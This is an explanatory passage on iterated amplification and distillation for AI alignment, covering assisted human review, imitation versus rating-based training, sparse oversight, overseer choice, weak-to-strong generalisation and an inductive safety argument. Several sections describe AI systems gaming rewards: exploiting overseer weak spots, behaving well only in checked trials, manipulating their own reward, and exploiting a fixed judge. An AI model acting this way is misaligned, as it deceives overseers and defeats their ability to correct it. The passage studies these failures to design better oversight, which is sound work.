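The final gain in the table, from 89.3% to 91.3%, may partly reflect practice, because the people who saw the evidence came from the same pool as the earlier raters and many may have had more experience by then. In a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and dividing the work between these practised raters and the AI gave 90.3%. The evidence no longer helped in that round, and showing raters the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. The comparison of 69.3% with 73.3% is more reliable, because both groups worked during the same period. In IDA both H and the model change over time, so assistance that works in one round may need testing again in the next.

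*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Default judgments are court rulings against people who did not respond to a claim, and reviewers had to check whether each case met seven requirements, such as a correct address for the debtor. In a sample of 204, people with an AI assistant consistently improved on unaided reviewers by more than the assistant alone did. IDA requires this comparison between assisted people and the model alone. The largest gains came on requirements where the assistant was already much better than people. The work was also easy to divide because the checks were separate and well defined.

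AI assistance may also make different overseers' judgments more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers rated one conference paper based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is far too little to establish an effect. But if shared critiques do pull people towards the same opinion, adding people to the overseer's side would be a weaker check than it seems.

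The evidence on debate is mixed too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a 2023 study in which debates between skilled people helped human judges, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In a 2024 study, debate gave no significant advantage over asking the judge directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. To simulate models that know more than their overseers, researchers have either hidden a text from the judge or used a weaker AI model as the judge, and neither is much like a person facing a more capable system. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about AI judges. If people can use a debate to correct themselves and weaker models cannot, experiments with such models will understate how much debate could help a human overseer.

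## How is the overseer's judgment trained into a faster model, and what does it cost?

Each round must train the judgment of the amplified overseer, Amp_n, into a faster model. Engineers can collect Amp_n's answers and train the next model to predict them, as in the permutation experiment. Or they can have the model answer first, have Amp_n rate the answer, and use RL to make highly rated answers more likely. The two methods place different demands on the overseer and the model, and they fail in different ways.

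### Predicting answers or earning ratings

To imitate Amp_n, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word of an answer, and training raises the probability of the word that Amp_n wrote. This requires finished answers from Amp_n, but no ratings or trial and error. It works well as long as the model can get close to those answers.

Christiano's *Against mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, gives an example of how imitation can go wrong when a robot can't match the person teaching it. The person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds in 95% of trials. In the other 5%, the pile collapses. The robot can either stack the blocks in ten seconds or fail in almost exactly the way the person does. If it always fails, it does the same thing as the person in 5% of trials, whereas if it always stacks slowly, it never does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot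 therefore imitates the person best by failing every time. A rater would prefer that it stack the blocks slowly.

IDA is prone to this problem because Amp_n is supposed to be better than a single copy of the model. The new model will often be unable to match Amp_n's answers exactly, and then what it learns depends on how training measures the closeness of its answers to Amp_n's.

With ratings, the model writes an answer, a, to a question, Q, and Amp_n gives it a rating, r. A basic RL method called REINFORCE then changes the model's adjustable numbers in proportion to

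r × ∇ log p(a | Q),

where p(a | Q) is the probability the model gave to that answer, and ∇ stands for the direction of change that raises it fastest. An answer rated 8 gets twice the push of an answer rated 4. Engineers usually subtract the rating they would expect for the question, so that answers below expectation become less likely. The model writes one word at a time and receives the rating only at the end, so training has to spread the credit over many words. But Amp_n rates the answer itself and does not wait to see its consequences in the world, which keeps this a narrow method.

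Ratings have an advantage because evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* points out that a model trained for approval might come up with ideas that no human would have had. It might also come up with useless ideas that sound convincing. Developers will notice flaws that appear quickly, but if the flaws take years to appear, training will seem to be going better than it is. Training on ratings therefore needs an overseer that can correctly judge any answer the training process is likely to find.

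The choice also affects how quickly the model learns. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, William_S (2019) expected imitation to be faster when human demonstrations give the model a good start, because the model then does not have to find good answers by chance. Ratings could be faster when the demonstrations are poor or hard to reproduce exactly. William_S was most optimistic about combining the two. Christiano commented on the post that he usually had RL in mind for the distillation step.

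Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked what would happen if the overseer had a weak spot. If training goes on for long enough, the model will produce an answer that exploits the weakness. That answer gets a high rating, so training makes it more common. William_S agreed, and thought imitation had the same problem. An overseer that is free to choose how it works may generate many candidate answers and keep the one it rates highest, and this search can find the same bad answer. William_S hoped the overseer could spend more effort on each candidate as the number of candidates grew, or reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one, but had not shown that either would work.

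*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports failures of this kind in a method where a "teacher" model scores the outputs of a "student" model. In one pairing of models, the outputs that the teacher favoured most were more often correct, but in another they were less often correct. The bad outputs in the second pairing were rare at first, but the teacher scored them highly, so training amplified them until the student's performance collapsed. Replacing the teacher with other models, including the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, led to a similar failure. The student recovered when the researchers excluded the bad outputs from training, and it avoided the collapse when it started from a cleaner range of outputs. A rare error in the overseer's ratings can therefore do much more damage than its initial frequency suggests.

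Christiano also proposed a compromise, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, in which the overseer makes its own work easier to copy. It takes the form of a game between H, the model and an evaluator, which is another AI system:

- H always completes the task, but tries to make the result look like the model's work.
- The model tries to make its result look like H's work.
- The evaluator guesses which result came from whom. A correct guess earns it 1 point and costs the model 1 point, and a wrong guess does the reverse.

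In the block-stacking example, H would learn to take ten seconds, and the robot could then imitate a success instead of a failure. The model never tries to achieve an outcome in the world, since only H makes choices aimed at completing the task. However, the model can learn a task only if H and the model can do it in the same way. If H can only walk and the model can only crawl, the game cannot teach the model to move at all. H also has to understand how the evaluator tells H and the model apart, which may require help from AI assistants.

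### Which questions the model practises

Whichever target engineers choose, the training questions must include the subquestions that H will ask. Christiano and colleagues chose their collections so that if a question could come up, each of its subquestions had a reasonable chance of coming up too. How often each kind of question comes up also matters, because it affects how much of the model's limited capacity goes to each.

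Drawing powers evenly would have made easy questions too rare in the permutation task, but in wildcard search, another of the five tasks, an even draw would have made hard questions too rare. A function f assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits, and the model has to add up f over all the strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0, where each star can be 0 or 1. H replaces the first star with 0 and then with 1, asks a copy of the model for both sums, and adds them. A question with six stars therefore leads to questions with five, and so on down to single strings, which H can look up. Of the 665 patterns with at least one star, 432 have only one or two stars, and just one has six. The experimenters drew the number of stars first, so the six-star question came up about once in six draws instead of about once in 665.

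Training on ratings requires an even broader collection, because the model also has to help produce the ratings. William_S illustrates this with an Atari game in which Amp_n rates moves and the model learns to find the best one. Getting better at finding moves does not obviously make the model better at rating them, so the loop could stall after one round.

The solution is to break the judgment itself into smaller questions. When H has to rate a move, H can ask a copy of the model for the most useful information about the move's consequences. Some answers are better than others, so RL can train the model to give better ones, which then lead to better ratings. The training collection must therefore include questions about the consequences of moves and about how useful a given piece of information is. If it contains only questions of the form "What is the best move?", the model isn't trained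 to become a better assistant to its overseer.

### Paying for only a few ratings

A rating from Amp_n may take hundreds of model calls and some of H's time, and RL may need millions of ratings. Christiano designed ALBA to ask for the costly reward in only a small share of cases. Arbital's *ai control on cheap* gives a simple way of doing this. Suppose engineers have a cheap reward, R, such as the amount of money the model earned, and a costly rating, A, from the overseer. They then do two things:

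- In every trial, they give the model the reward R.
- In a randomly chosen share of trials, ε (epsilon), they also consult the overseer and add a correction of (A − R)/ε.

The average reward is R + ε × (A − R)/ε, which equals A, so on average the model learns from the overseer's rating even though it usually receives only R.

Suppose the cheap reward for some behaviour is 70, the overseer would rate it 60, and engineers check 1% of trials. The model receives 70 in 99 out of 100 trials and 70 − (10 × 100) = −930 in the other. The average reward is 60, which matches the overseer's rating, but individual rewards have a standard deviation of about 100 points. If the cheap reward had been 61, the standard deviation would be about 10. The closer the cheap reward is to the overseer's rating, the fewer checks training needs.

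Engineers can approximate the overseer's rating more closely by training a reward model to predict it. They use the prediction as the reward in every trial and correct it in a fraction ε of trials, as before. How hard the reward model is to train depends on how hard it is to learn what the overseer approves of, which may have little to do with how hard the task is. Christiano therefore hoped that the overhead would stay roughly constant as tasks become more difficult and models more capable. Engineers could further reduce the number of ratings by asking the overseer to rate the most informative cases.

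The calculation assumes that the model cannot tell which trials the overseer will check. If it could, it would do best by seeking the overseer's approval in those trials and the easily computed reward in the rest. Rare errors are also a problem. If 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful and the overseer checks 1% of answers, it will see, on average, one harmful answer for every million the model gives. Christiano expected that the need to catch adversarial errors would set the minimum number of checks, since a capable model could learn what the overseer wants from very few examples.

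### A chain of models or a single one

IDA is easiest to describe as a chain of models. Engineers can freeze each one after training and test it before it assists the overseer. But training many separate models is expensive, and in 2017 Christiano thought it looked unlike anything machine-learning engineers would do in practice. He suggested replacing the chain with a single model that trains continuously while copies of it help H judge its work. In an intermediate version, each new model starts from the previous one's state and trains under the supervision of H and that earlier model.

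The 2018 experiments used a single model, X, and ran four processes in parallel:

1. H answers some questions with the help of copies of X, and software records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. A second model learns from these records to predict H's decisions.
3. The second model takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers a much larger number of questions. Software stores each question with its final answer.
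4. X learns to predict the stored answers.

Each process changes the data for the others. When X improves, H and the second model receive better replies, so they produce better answers for X to learn from. The second model also has to keep learning to predict how H will respond, because X gives new kinds of replies as it trains.

This arrangement can be unstable. If X briefly gets worse at third powers, the error immediately enters the labels for sixth and seventh powers, and X then learns from those labels. Christiano and colleagues therefore did not use the current version of X as the assistant. They used Polyak averaging, in which the assistant's adjustable numbers are a running average of X's numbers over a certain period, in this case about 1,000 batches of training data. A common form of this is

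new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current X.

A fluctuation that lasts one batch then moves the assistant by only a thousandth of the fluctuation's size. The delay from averaging is short compared with the whole training run of 100,000 to 200,000 batches. In early experiments, the averaging seemed to make training more stable without noticeably slowing learning.

Experiments with language models have led to similar conclusions. The teacher is a version of the model in training, often with extra information such as feedback on an earlier attempt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that training diverged when the current model was its own teacher, because small random changes fed back on themselves. A frozen copy was stable but fell behind because it did not reflect what the model had learned. An averaged copy gave the best results.

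*It Takes Two* (2026) reports the same pattern when teaching models to handle private information appropriately. An update rate of 0.0001 left the teacher too far behind the model, while a rate of 0.01 could improve the final scores but made training less stable. The researchers chose 0.001, the rate in the formula above. *Co-rewarding* (2025) adds a simple form of amplification, in which an averaged copy of the model answers each question several times and the majority answer becomes the label. The copy follows the model quickly at first and more slowly later.

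Averaging does not always help, however. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that a teacher with an update rate of 0.05 did worse than one that never changed. Training made the model more confident and its answers shorter. When the teacher picked up this confidence, it trained the model to be more confident still, and reasoning got worse. A rate of 0.05 is fairly fast, but a slower one might only have delayed the drift, since averaging removes only errors that cancel over time, not those that always point in the same direction.

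The chain offers some protection against this. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) describes a modern equivalent, in which engineers replace the teacher with the current model every M steps and freeze it in between, so that changes to the model can't affect its teacher until the next replacement. Under continuous averaging, each step contaminates the teacher only slightly, but the contamination can build up over a long run. Engineers can also use the frozen period to test the model before it becomes the next teacher, although a schedule that replaces the teacher automatically doesn't include such a test.

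### When the model influences its own reward

Christiano's main worry about the single-model version was manipulation. If H consults the model about how to reward that same model, training can settle into a state where the model manipulates the reward and the manipulated reward favours manipulation. For example, H might ask a copy of the model whether an answer is good, and the copy might approve one that is persuasive but wrong. The answer then earns a high reward, so training makes both the persuasive style and the tendency to approve it more common.

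A simple calculation shows why such a state can last. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 point from a sound assessment and 0 from a corrupted one, and a manipulative answer earns the reverse. Honesty earns more on average as long as less than half of the assessments are corrupted, so training reduces the corruption. Above half, manipulation earns more and training increases the corruption. Complete honesty and complete manipulation are therefore both stable, and the reward alone can't distinguish them because it is high in both.

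Something like this happened in an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). A language model wrote solutions to reasoning problems and was rewarded based on its own answers to questions about those solutions. Accuracy improved at first. When the researchers continued training long past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write solutions that made it answer "Yes" even when the solutions were wrong, and its reasoning had become formulaic and detached from the task.

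Christiano suggested two remedies. The overseer can sometimes judge without the current model's help, or it can sometimes consult an old version of the model. Programs that learn games by playing against themselves sometimes use the second remedy to keep training stable.

If H judges alone only occasionally, those judgments need to count for more than the assisted ones. Suppose every assisted assessment is corrupted and H judges alone in one case out of ten. If all cases count equally, manipulation earns an average of 0.9 points and honesty earns 0.1. The correction formula from ALBA's cost-saving scheme makes the independent judgments count ten times as much, so honesty earns an average of 1 point and manipulation earns 0.

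Preventing the bad state may be much easier than escaping it. In the experiment with reasoning problems, training stayed stable when the judge saw the true answer for 10% of the problems, or even just 1%. But this works only where someone knows the true answer or H can judge unaided, and the hardest questions in IDA meet neither condition.

For those questions, an old version of the model can help H, but only if it dates from before the manipulation began. The averaged assistant from the 2018 experiments is a poor substitute because it soon picks up any lasting habit of the model's. Under the formula above, its original numbers make up less than 1% of the average after 5,000 batches. However, a fixed judge gives the model time to find the judge's weaknesses. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), a model trained on search tasks began to exploit its judge when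 the judge was kept fixed. Retraining the judge on data from the system itself greatly reduced this, and a small amount of real data improved the results further. An old version is therefore most useful as an occasional check alongside a judge that is updated as the model changes. Christiano noted that both of his remedies bring back some of the structure of the chain, though they may need fewer resources.

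The single-model version also makes it harder to throttle a model, which means deliberately limiting its capability so that its overseer stays ahead of it. In a chain, engineers can stop training X_(n+1) before it overtakes Amp_n, because Amp_n relies on a different, frozen model. With a single model, limiting the model also limits the help the overseer gets. If the model suddenly improves, an assistant based on its average over the past 1,000 batches will lag behind it just when the overseer most needs to keep up. Christiano saw no straightforward way to guarantee gradual progress in this version, and considered this an even more serious problem than manipulation for any approach that depends on throttling.

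### Adding up the cost

In 2017 Christiano broke down the extra cost of training as follows:

overhead = training slowdown + (overseer calls per model call × cost of one overseer call).

The slowdown covers the extra model calls needed to learn from a learned reward and to make the model behave well in unfamiliar situations. Christiano said he would be happy with values like 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%. The overseer would then give one judgment for every 10,000 model calls in training, and each judgment would take another 1,000 calls, adding 10%. The slowdown would add the other 10%.

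The result is very sensitive to the last two numbers. Christiano mentioned one overseer call per hundred model calls as an example of what training might need, and asked whether an overseer call might cost as much as a million model calls. With the slowdown still at 10%, the formula gives:

| Overseer calls per model call | Cost of an overseer call, in model calls | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|
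| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1,010% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,010% |

The second case would make training take about 11 times the usual resources, and the third about 101 times. A more careful overseer is therefore practical only if it is consulted less often during training.

In the 2018 experiments, producing the amplified answers roughly doubled the computation per question, an overhead well above the target. Each amplified answer took between 3 and 10 calls to X and as many to the model that stood in for H. The researchers trained X on each answer about ten times, so producing an answer took about as much computation as training on it. This did not make training take longer, because a second machine produced the answers in parallel. Training did need somewhat more steps than it would have with correct answers from the start. The researchers also had X read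 each permutation or other set of data once and then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times as fast.

The number of queries H answered over a whole training run ranged from 6,000 for evaluating a chain of assignments to 24,000 for finding shortest paths. Learning the same tasks from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more queries, but thought that learning how to split a problem would usually still take much less data than learning to solve it from examples.

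Two studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest how much computation one overseer call might take today. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checking rater 50 times per sentence, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a model make eight attempts at each software repair before selecting one. If an overseer call takes at least 50 model calls, training can include at most one per 500 model calls to keep this part of the overhead at 10%. If it takes at least eight, the limit is one per 80. Both limits are much looser than one in 10,000. But neither study trained a new model on the results, so they don't show how often training would need to consult such an overseer or how much this would slow it down. They also leave out the cost of human time, which could easily exceed the cost of computation.

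A chain of separate models adds to the bill. Ten models that cost the same to train would cost ten times as much as one. But early models are less capable and may need much less training. If each takes 20% as long to train as the next, the total, relative to the cost of the last model, is

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

All the earlier models together then add only 25%. If each model takes half as long to train as the next, a long chain takes twice as long as its last model alone, and if each takes 90% as long, the chain takes ten times as long. Engineers can reduce these times by starting each model from the state of the previous one.

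Christiano guessed that society could cope if aligned AI were 10% more expensive than the alternative, or perhaps even twice as expensive. Suppose every model in a chain has a 20% overhead. If each model takes 20% as long to train as the next, the whole chain costs 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 times as much as training the last model in the ordinary way, which is less than the twofold cost he thought might be tolerable. If each takes half as long as the next, the chain costs 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 times as much, which is more than that.

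## Who is the first overseer, and when can it step back?

Consulting an overseer is worthwhile only if its judgments are good. In the first round, no trained model can help improve them, so the first overseer has to supply whatever the loop needs at the start.

### What the first overseer has to supply

The first overseer, H, needs acceptable values because H's choices define what counts as a good answer. If H and the eventual user are different people, H also has to want to help the user. For example, if H is a city's transit consultant who quietly prefers trams, a model that learns perfectly from H will give answers that favor trams too.

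Good values may still be hard to pass on. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a forum post replying to Christiano, argues that his approach depends on people having a notion of "corrigibility", which roughly means being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. Amplification has to preserve this notion. The post compares it to a human translator's knowledge, much of which the translator may be unable to put into words. If corrigibility is similar, H might treat the user well when considering a whole request but lose some of that sense when the request arrives in small pieces.

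H must also be able to answer the easiest questions alone, split harder ones and combine the replies, but does not need to be able to solve the hardest ones. In the permutation task, two rules and the ability to look up single numbers were enough.

ALBA, Christiano's 2016 version of the loop, also required H to be much more capable than the first trained model. A model far less capable than H is unlikely to find answers that look good to H but aren't, so H's ratings are safer to train on.

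### Why later rounds inherit its mistakes

Suppose H in the permutation task follows a faulty rule that omits the extra step for odd powers. For σ^3(x), H gives σ^2(x), which is one step short, and X_1 learns to do the same. In round 2, H builds seventh powers from two of the model's third powers. Each third power is one step short and H omits another step, so the answer is three steps short. By round 5, the answer for σ^63(x) is 31 steps short. The model outputs 3 for σ^63(1), when the correct answer is 4. Only the powers 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 reliably come out right.

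Nothing in the loop would reveal the fault, because each label agrees with the labels it was built from. Someone could still find it by counting steps along the arrows. A mistaken value judgment is harder to find. If H never thinks to ask how wheelchair users reach the platforms, the model gets no practice with that question. When H later asks the model which groups a design serves badly, the reply will probably leave out wheelchair users, and H will have even less reason to think of them. If H notices the mistake, H can still correct it, but engineers then have to retrain every model that learned from it.

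Occasional mistakes matter less. If H sometimes gives a wrong label when tired, the errors follow no simple pattern, and the model may learn H's usual rule without learning the errors.

### Five candidates

The overseer doesn't have to be one person. The main candidates differ in cost, in what they can judge and in whose values they pass on:

| First overseer | Cost | What it can judge | Whose values it carries |
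|---|---|---|---|
| One person | That person's time for each judgment | What that person can understand | The person's own |
| A trained group | Several people's time for each judgment, plus training | A wider range of subjects, with fewer chance errors | Those of the members and of whoever selects and instructs them |
| A hand-written algorithm | Programming it once, then very little | Tasks with exact rules | The programmer's, as far as the rules express any |
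| A model that imitates a person's decisions | Thousands of recorded decisions or more, then model calls | Cases similar to the recorded ones | The person's, as far as the records show them |
| A language model applying written principles | Writing the principles, then model calls | Any question the model understands | Those of the principles' authors and of the people who shaped the model's training |

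A single person gives the most consistent standard, but the model also learns that person's blind spots. A group can reduce those blind spots. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the majority verdict of several people was right more often than one person's. But if the members all trained with the same faulty instructions, they will agree on the wrong answer. A group also has to settle conflicts of values, and a majority vote on the two transit designs could regularly overrule the isolated residents.

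Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm as the overseer, H, in all their 2018 experiments. This let them test the training process with few resources, but they acknowledged that it gave no evidence on whether people can split up real tasks. An algorithm can check some of the answers it gets from copies of the model. In one task, H must find the distance between two points, x and y, in a network of one-way links. If no direct link exists, H asks a copy of the model for the first stop on the route and looks up whether a link from x leads there. If so, H asks for the distance from that stop to y and adds 1. If not, H answers "?" instead of giving a distance that could be wrong. Nobody could write a comparable check for whether a transit design treats residents fairly.

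### A model that imitates the overseer

Although H was an algorithm, the experimenters limited how often they consulted it, as they would have to with a person. The second model, which they called the "human predictor", H′, took H's place most of the time. It learns to predict what H would write next at each point in a transcript of H's work. Like H, it never sees the whole permutation or network.

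The question "What is σ^13(1)?" shows how little H′ has to learn. The experiment used binary notation for powers, so 13 is 1101. Deleting the last digit leaves 110, or 6, which is the power H needs for the subquestions. H′ therefore has to delete a digit, copy the first reply into the second subquestion, and look up one more number if the deleted digit was 1. It doesn't need to know where any of the arrows lead, whereas the main model, X, has to learn to work out where up to 63 arrows lead in a permutation it has never seen before.

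This is why H′ needed far less data than learning the full tasks would have taken. Christiano and colleagues expected the same advantage on realistic tasks, because splitting up a task with X's help is easier than solving it without X. However, predicting a person's decisions might require a high-quality language model.

H′ has to keep learning because X's replies change. In the network task, X starts by guessing randomly. The first training networks had 8 points with an average of two outgoing links each, so a random guess at the next stop would pass H's check only about a quarter of the time. In most early transcripts, H gives up with a "?". As X improves, H more often goes on to ask for the remaining distance. If engineers stopped collecting transcripts early, H′ would have few examples of this step and would not learn how H uses a good assistant.

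If H is a human, the transcripts would also have to show how that person weighs values. They might include a hundred of H's choices between cost and ridership but no case in which the cheaper design cuts off a village. H′ would then have to guess what H would do in such a case, and X would learn from the guess as though it were H's decision.

### Written principles as the overseer

People can also state their values in writing and have a language model apply them. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. In the first stage, a model answered a question, criticised its answer against a written principle and revised it, and engineers trained a model on the revised answers. In the second stage, a model chose the answer in each pair that better followed the principles. Engineers used these choices to train a reward model, which supplied the rewards for RL.

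Constitutional AI relied on human judgment as well as its principles. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that it still began with a phase of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward. In that sense the first overseer was a group of human raters, and the model that later applied the principles had already learned from those raters.

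A written principle also leaves much of the judgment to the model that reads it. For example, "Give fair weight to isolated residents" doesn't specify how much longer other people's journeys may become to keep a bus running to a remote district. The model decides this based on its earlier training, so the people who wrote the principle may not get the trade-off they intended.

Later versions changed who writes the principles and how models learn from them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, which drew on a wider range of values than the company's own. In OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" (2024), a model reads written safety rules, reasons about how they apply and answers. A second model with access to the rules grades the result. Engineers then train a model on the reasoning and answers without showing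 it the rules. This is close to a round of IDA in which the rules provide the amplification.

Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It explains the reasons for its values, whereas the earlier version listed separate principles. Claude models use it to write training examples and rank answers. The explanations should help with cases that no rule covers, but the model interpreting them is still similar to the one being trained. If both models misread a passage in the same way, the error won't show up in the rankings.

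### From solving to rare consultation

At the start of the loop, H answers whatever questions it can alone. Once the model can answer simple questions, H mainly coordinates copies of the model. Christiano and colleagues thought that a very sophisticated model might even take over finding useful subquestions. If H′ also makes most of the routine decisions, H is needed only for new kinds of cases or to check the results.

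Writers disagree about how far H should withdraw. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the proposal, describes a loop with a human in every amplified system. Cotra's summary likewise called amplification an interactive process directed by human decisions. Nguyen, in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), found this plausible only while models were still learning how to break down tasks. After that, Nguyen expected AI systems to do both amplification and distillation themselves, because developers who kept people in the loop would fall behind.

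Nguyen described IDA as a search for AI that "we can still correct once it's running". A reader asked how that could be true if one AI system was overseeing another, and who "we" would then be. Another commenter suggested that people could still tell the system to stop so they could modify its algorithm, and that the system would let them.

That is a reasonable account of what correction could mean, but it doesn't explain how people would know when to step in. A system could accept every correction and still drift for many rounds if nobody noticed a problem. H can therefore safely step back from individual answers only if someone keeps checking the results and understands enough to recognise a mistake.

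*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives an idea of how much of this work AI systems can now do. It describes AI agents that design further training to correct one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or flattery of the user. In an early trial, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, which brought its alignment scores close to those of the released model. The trial covered only ten kinds of failure, all of which people had already identified and knew how to measure. It doesn't show that an AI system could safely run the process when nobody has thought to look for the failure.

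### When the model starts out ahead

In Christiano's original proposal, the model began by answering at random, and H knew more than it did. Engineers now usually start with a pretrained language model, which has learned from a large amount of text and outperforms people on many tasks. Jain and colleagues' AI rater, for example, was more accurate overall than the people in the study.

A pretrained model can help H from the first round, but no overseer that we have reason to trust has shaped its behaviour yet. ALBA's requirement is also unmet on any task where the model is more capable than H, because the model may find answers whose faults H can't see. It is then unclear whether a weaker overseer can still provide a useful training signal.

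Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 with small AI models in the place of human overseers:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples, with some mistakes.
3. They trained a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

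They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (large model with correct labels − weak supervisor).

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, which the researchers called weak-to-strong generalisation. They thought the student had already learned much of what it needed in pretraining, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do.

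The size of the effect varied greatly. On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. An extra training term trained the student to keep its own confident predictions even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. But when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. That task is the most like H's role in IDA, because it involves judging what people want.

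The same study tested a chain of models, each labelling examples for a slightly larger one. Using two intermediate models improved the results on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students. In early experiments, the chain helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all with people's preferences. Each model labelled the examples alone, without amplification, so the experiment tested only part of IDA.

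A weak overseer can also provide too many labels. With unlimited data, a student that fits the labels perfectly will copy every mistake and gain nothing. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than its overseer. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a 2025 study of language models in which additional labels from the weaker model eventually removed the gain, even when the student was much larger. Closer imitation of the overseer is an improvement in IDA as Christiano described it, but it can make the model worse when the overseer is weaker than the model.

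More recent work helps explain which of a supervisor's mistakes a student inherits. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simplified mathematical model of the process. Pretraining made improvement possible by giving the student a good starting point, but progress stopped at a limit that depended on the supervisor's bias. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) showed that a class of simple students inherit the errors they can represent and filter out others. In one example, two supervisors had the same average squared error of 5, but the student did better than its teacher with one (an error of 3) and worse with the other (an error of 6).

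This is less encouraging when the overseer is a human rather than a small model. Burns and colleagues warned that future models may find human mistakes easy to imitate, because they will probably have learned a great deal about how people behave. Their large models were not as familiar with small models' mistakes. The large models had also read many human-level answers during pretraining, which may have made abilities at that level unusually easy to bring out, whereas a model that exceeds every human has no examples at its own level to draw on.

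A smaller difference in capability between supervisor and student may help. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a student with 7 billion parameters improved much more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion. This suggests amplification could be useful even when the model starts out more capable than H, since helping H judge better would narrow the difference. But Burns and colleagues did not see this pattern in their language tasks, where larger students recovered more of the performance gap.

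AI agents have since improved on the methods that people designed. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, from Anthropic, describes an experiment on two small open models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Two researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had far more working time, with 800 hours in total, while two people have at most 336 hours in a week. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. But a computer could calculate the share of the gap recovered because the task had correct labels. The hardest questions in IDA have no such labels, so it would be much harder to tell whether the agents had found a better method.

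Even a few trustworthy labels can make a large difference. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which the unlabelled data and the supervisors' answers were identical, but the best way to combine the supervisors was different. Correct labels could show which situation was the real one, but more data of the same kind could not, because disagreements between supervisors give no information about errors they all share. For the students Li and Cai studied, the number of correct labels needed to choose well depended on how many differences between the supervisors remained unresolved, and did not grow with the complexity of the student. An overseer could therefore leave most of the labelling to others and label only a few cases itself, provided it can get those right.

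## Why would each round keep the model aligned?

Only the first model learns directly from people. Every later model learns from an overseer that relies on an earlier model, so the loop is safe only if alignment passes from one model to the next. Christiano argues by induction that it does. A proof by induction shows that a claim is true of the first item in a series, and that whenever it is true of one item, it is true of the next.

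### The steps of the argument

In ALBA, the induction has a base case and two lemmas, which are supporting claims:

- Base case: the first overseer, H, is aligned.
- Oversight lemma: if an aligned overseer trains a model that is less capable than itself, the model will be aligned.
- Bootstrapping lemma: if a model is aligned, then H working with many copies of it is aligned too, and more capable than the model.

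Applying the lemmas in turn gives the following sequence:

1. H is aligned, by the base case.
2. H trains X_1, which is less capable than H. By the oversight lemma, X_1 is aligned.
3. H works with copies of X_1. By the bootstrapping lemma, Amp_1 is aligned and more capable than X_1.
4. Amp_1 trains X_2, which is more capable than X_1 but less capable than Amp_1. By the oversight lemma, X_2 is aligned.
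5. The last two steps repeat for X_3, X_4 and so on.

With oversight alone, each model would be less capable than the one that trained it. Amplification has to make up for this loss in every round without introducing new aims.

Christiano had not formalised the argument when he restated it in 2017, and he was unsure that anyone could do so completely. He put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work for the most advanced model-free RL at "perhaps as high as 50%". *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* objects that the parts of ALBA are merely plausible, which gives researchers little to build on. A formal analysis would need a mathematical model of people as reasoners with limited computing power, and evidence that real people fit it. Christiano replied that he was aiming for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each,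 and didn't expect a formal proof.

### Alignment at a given capacity

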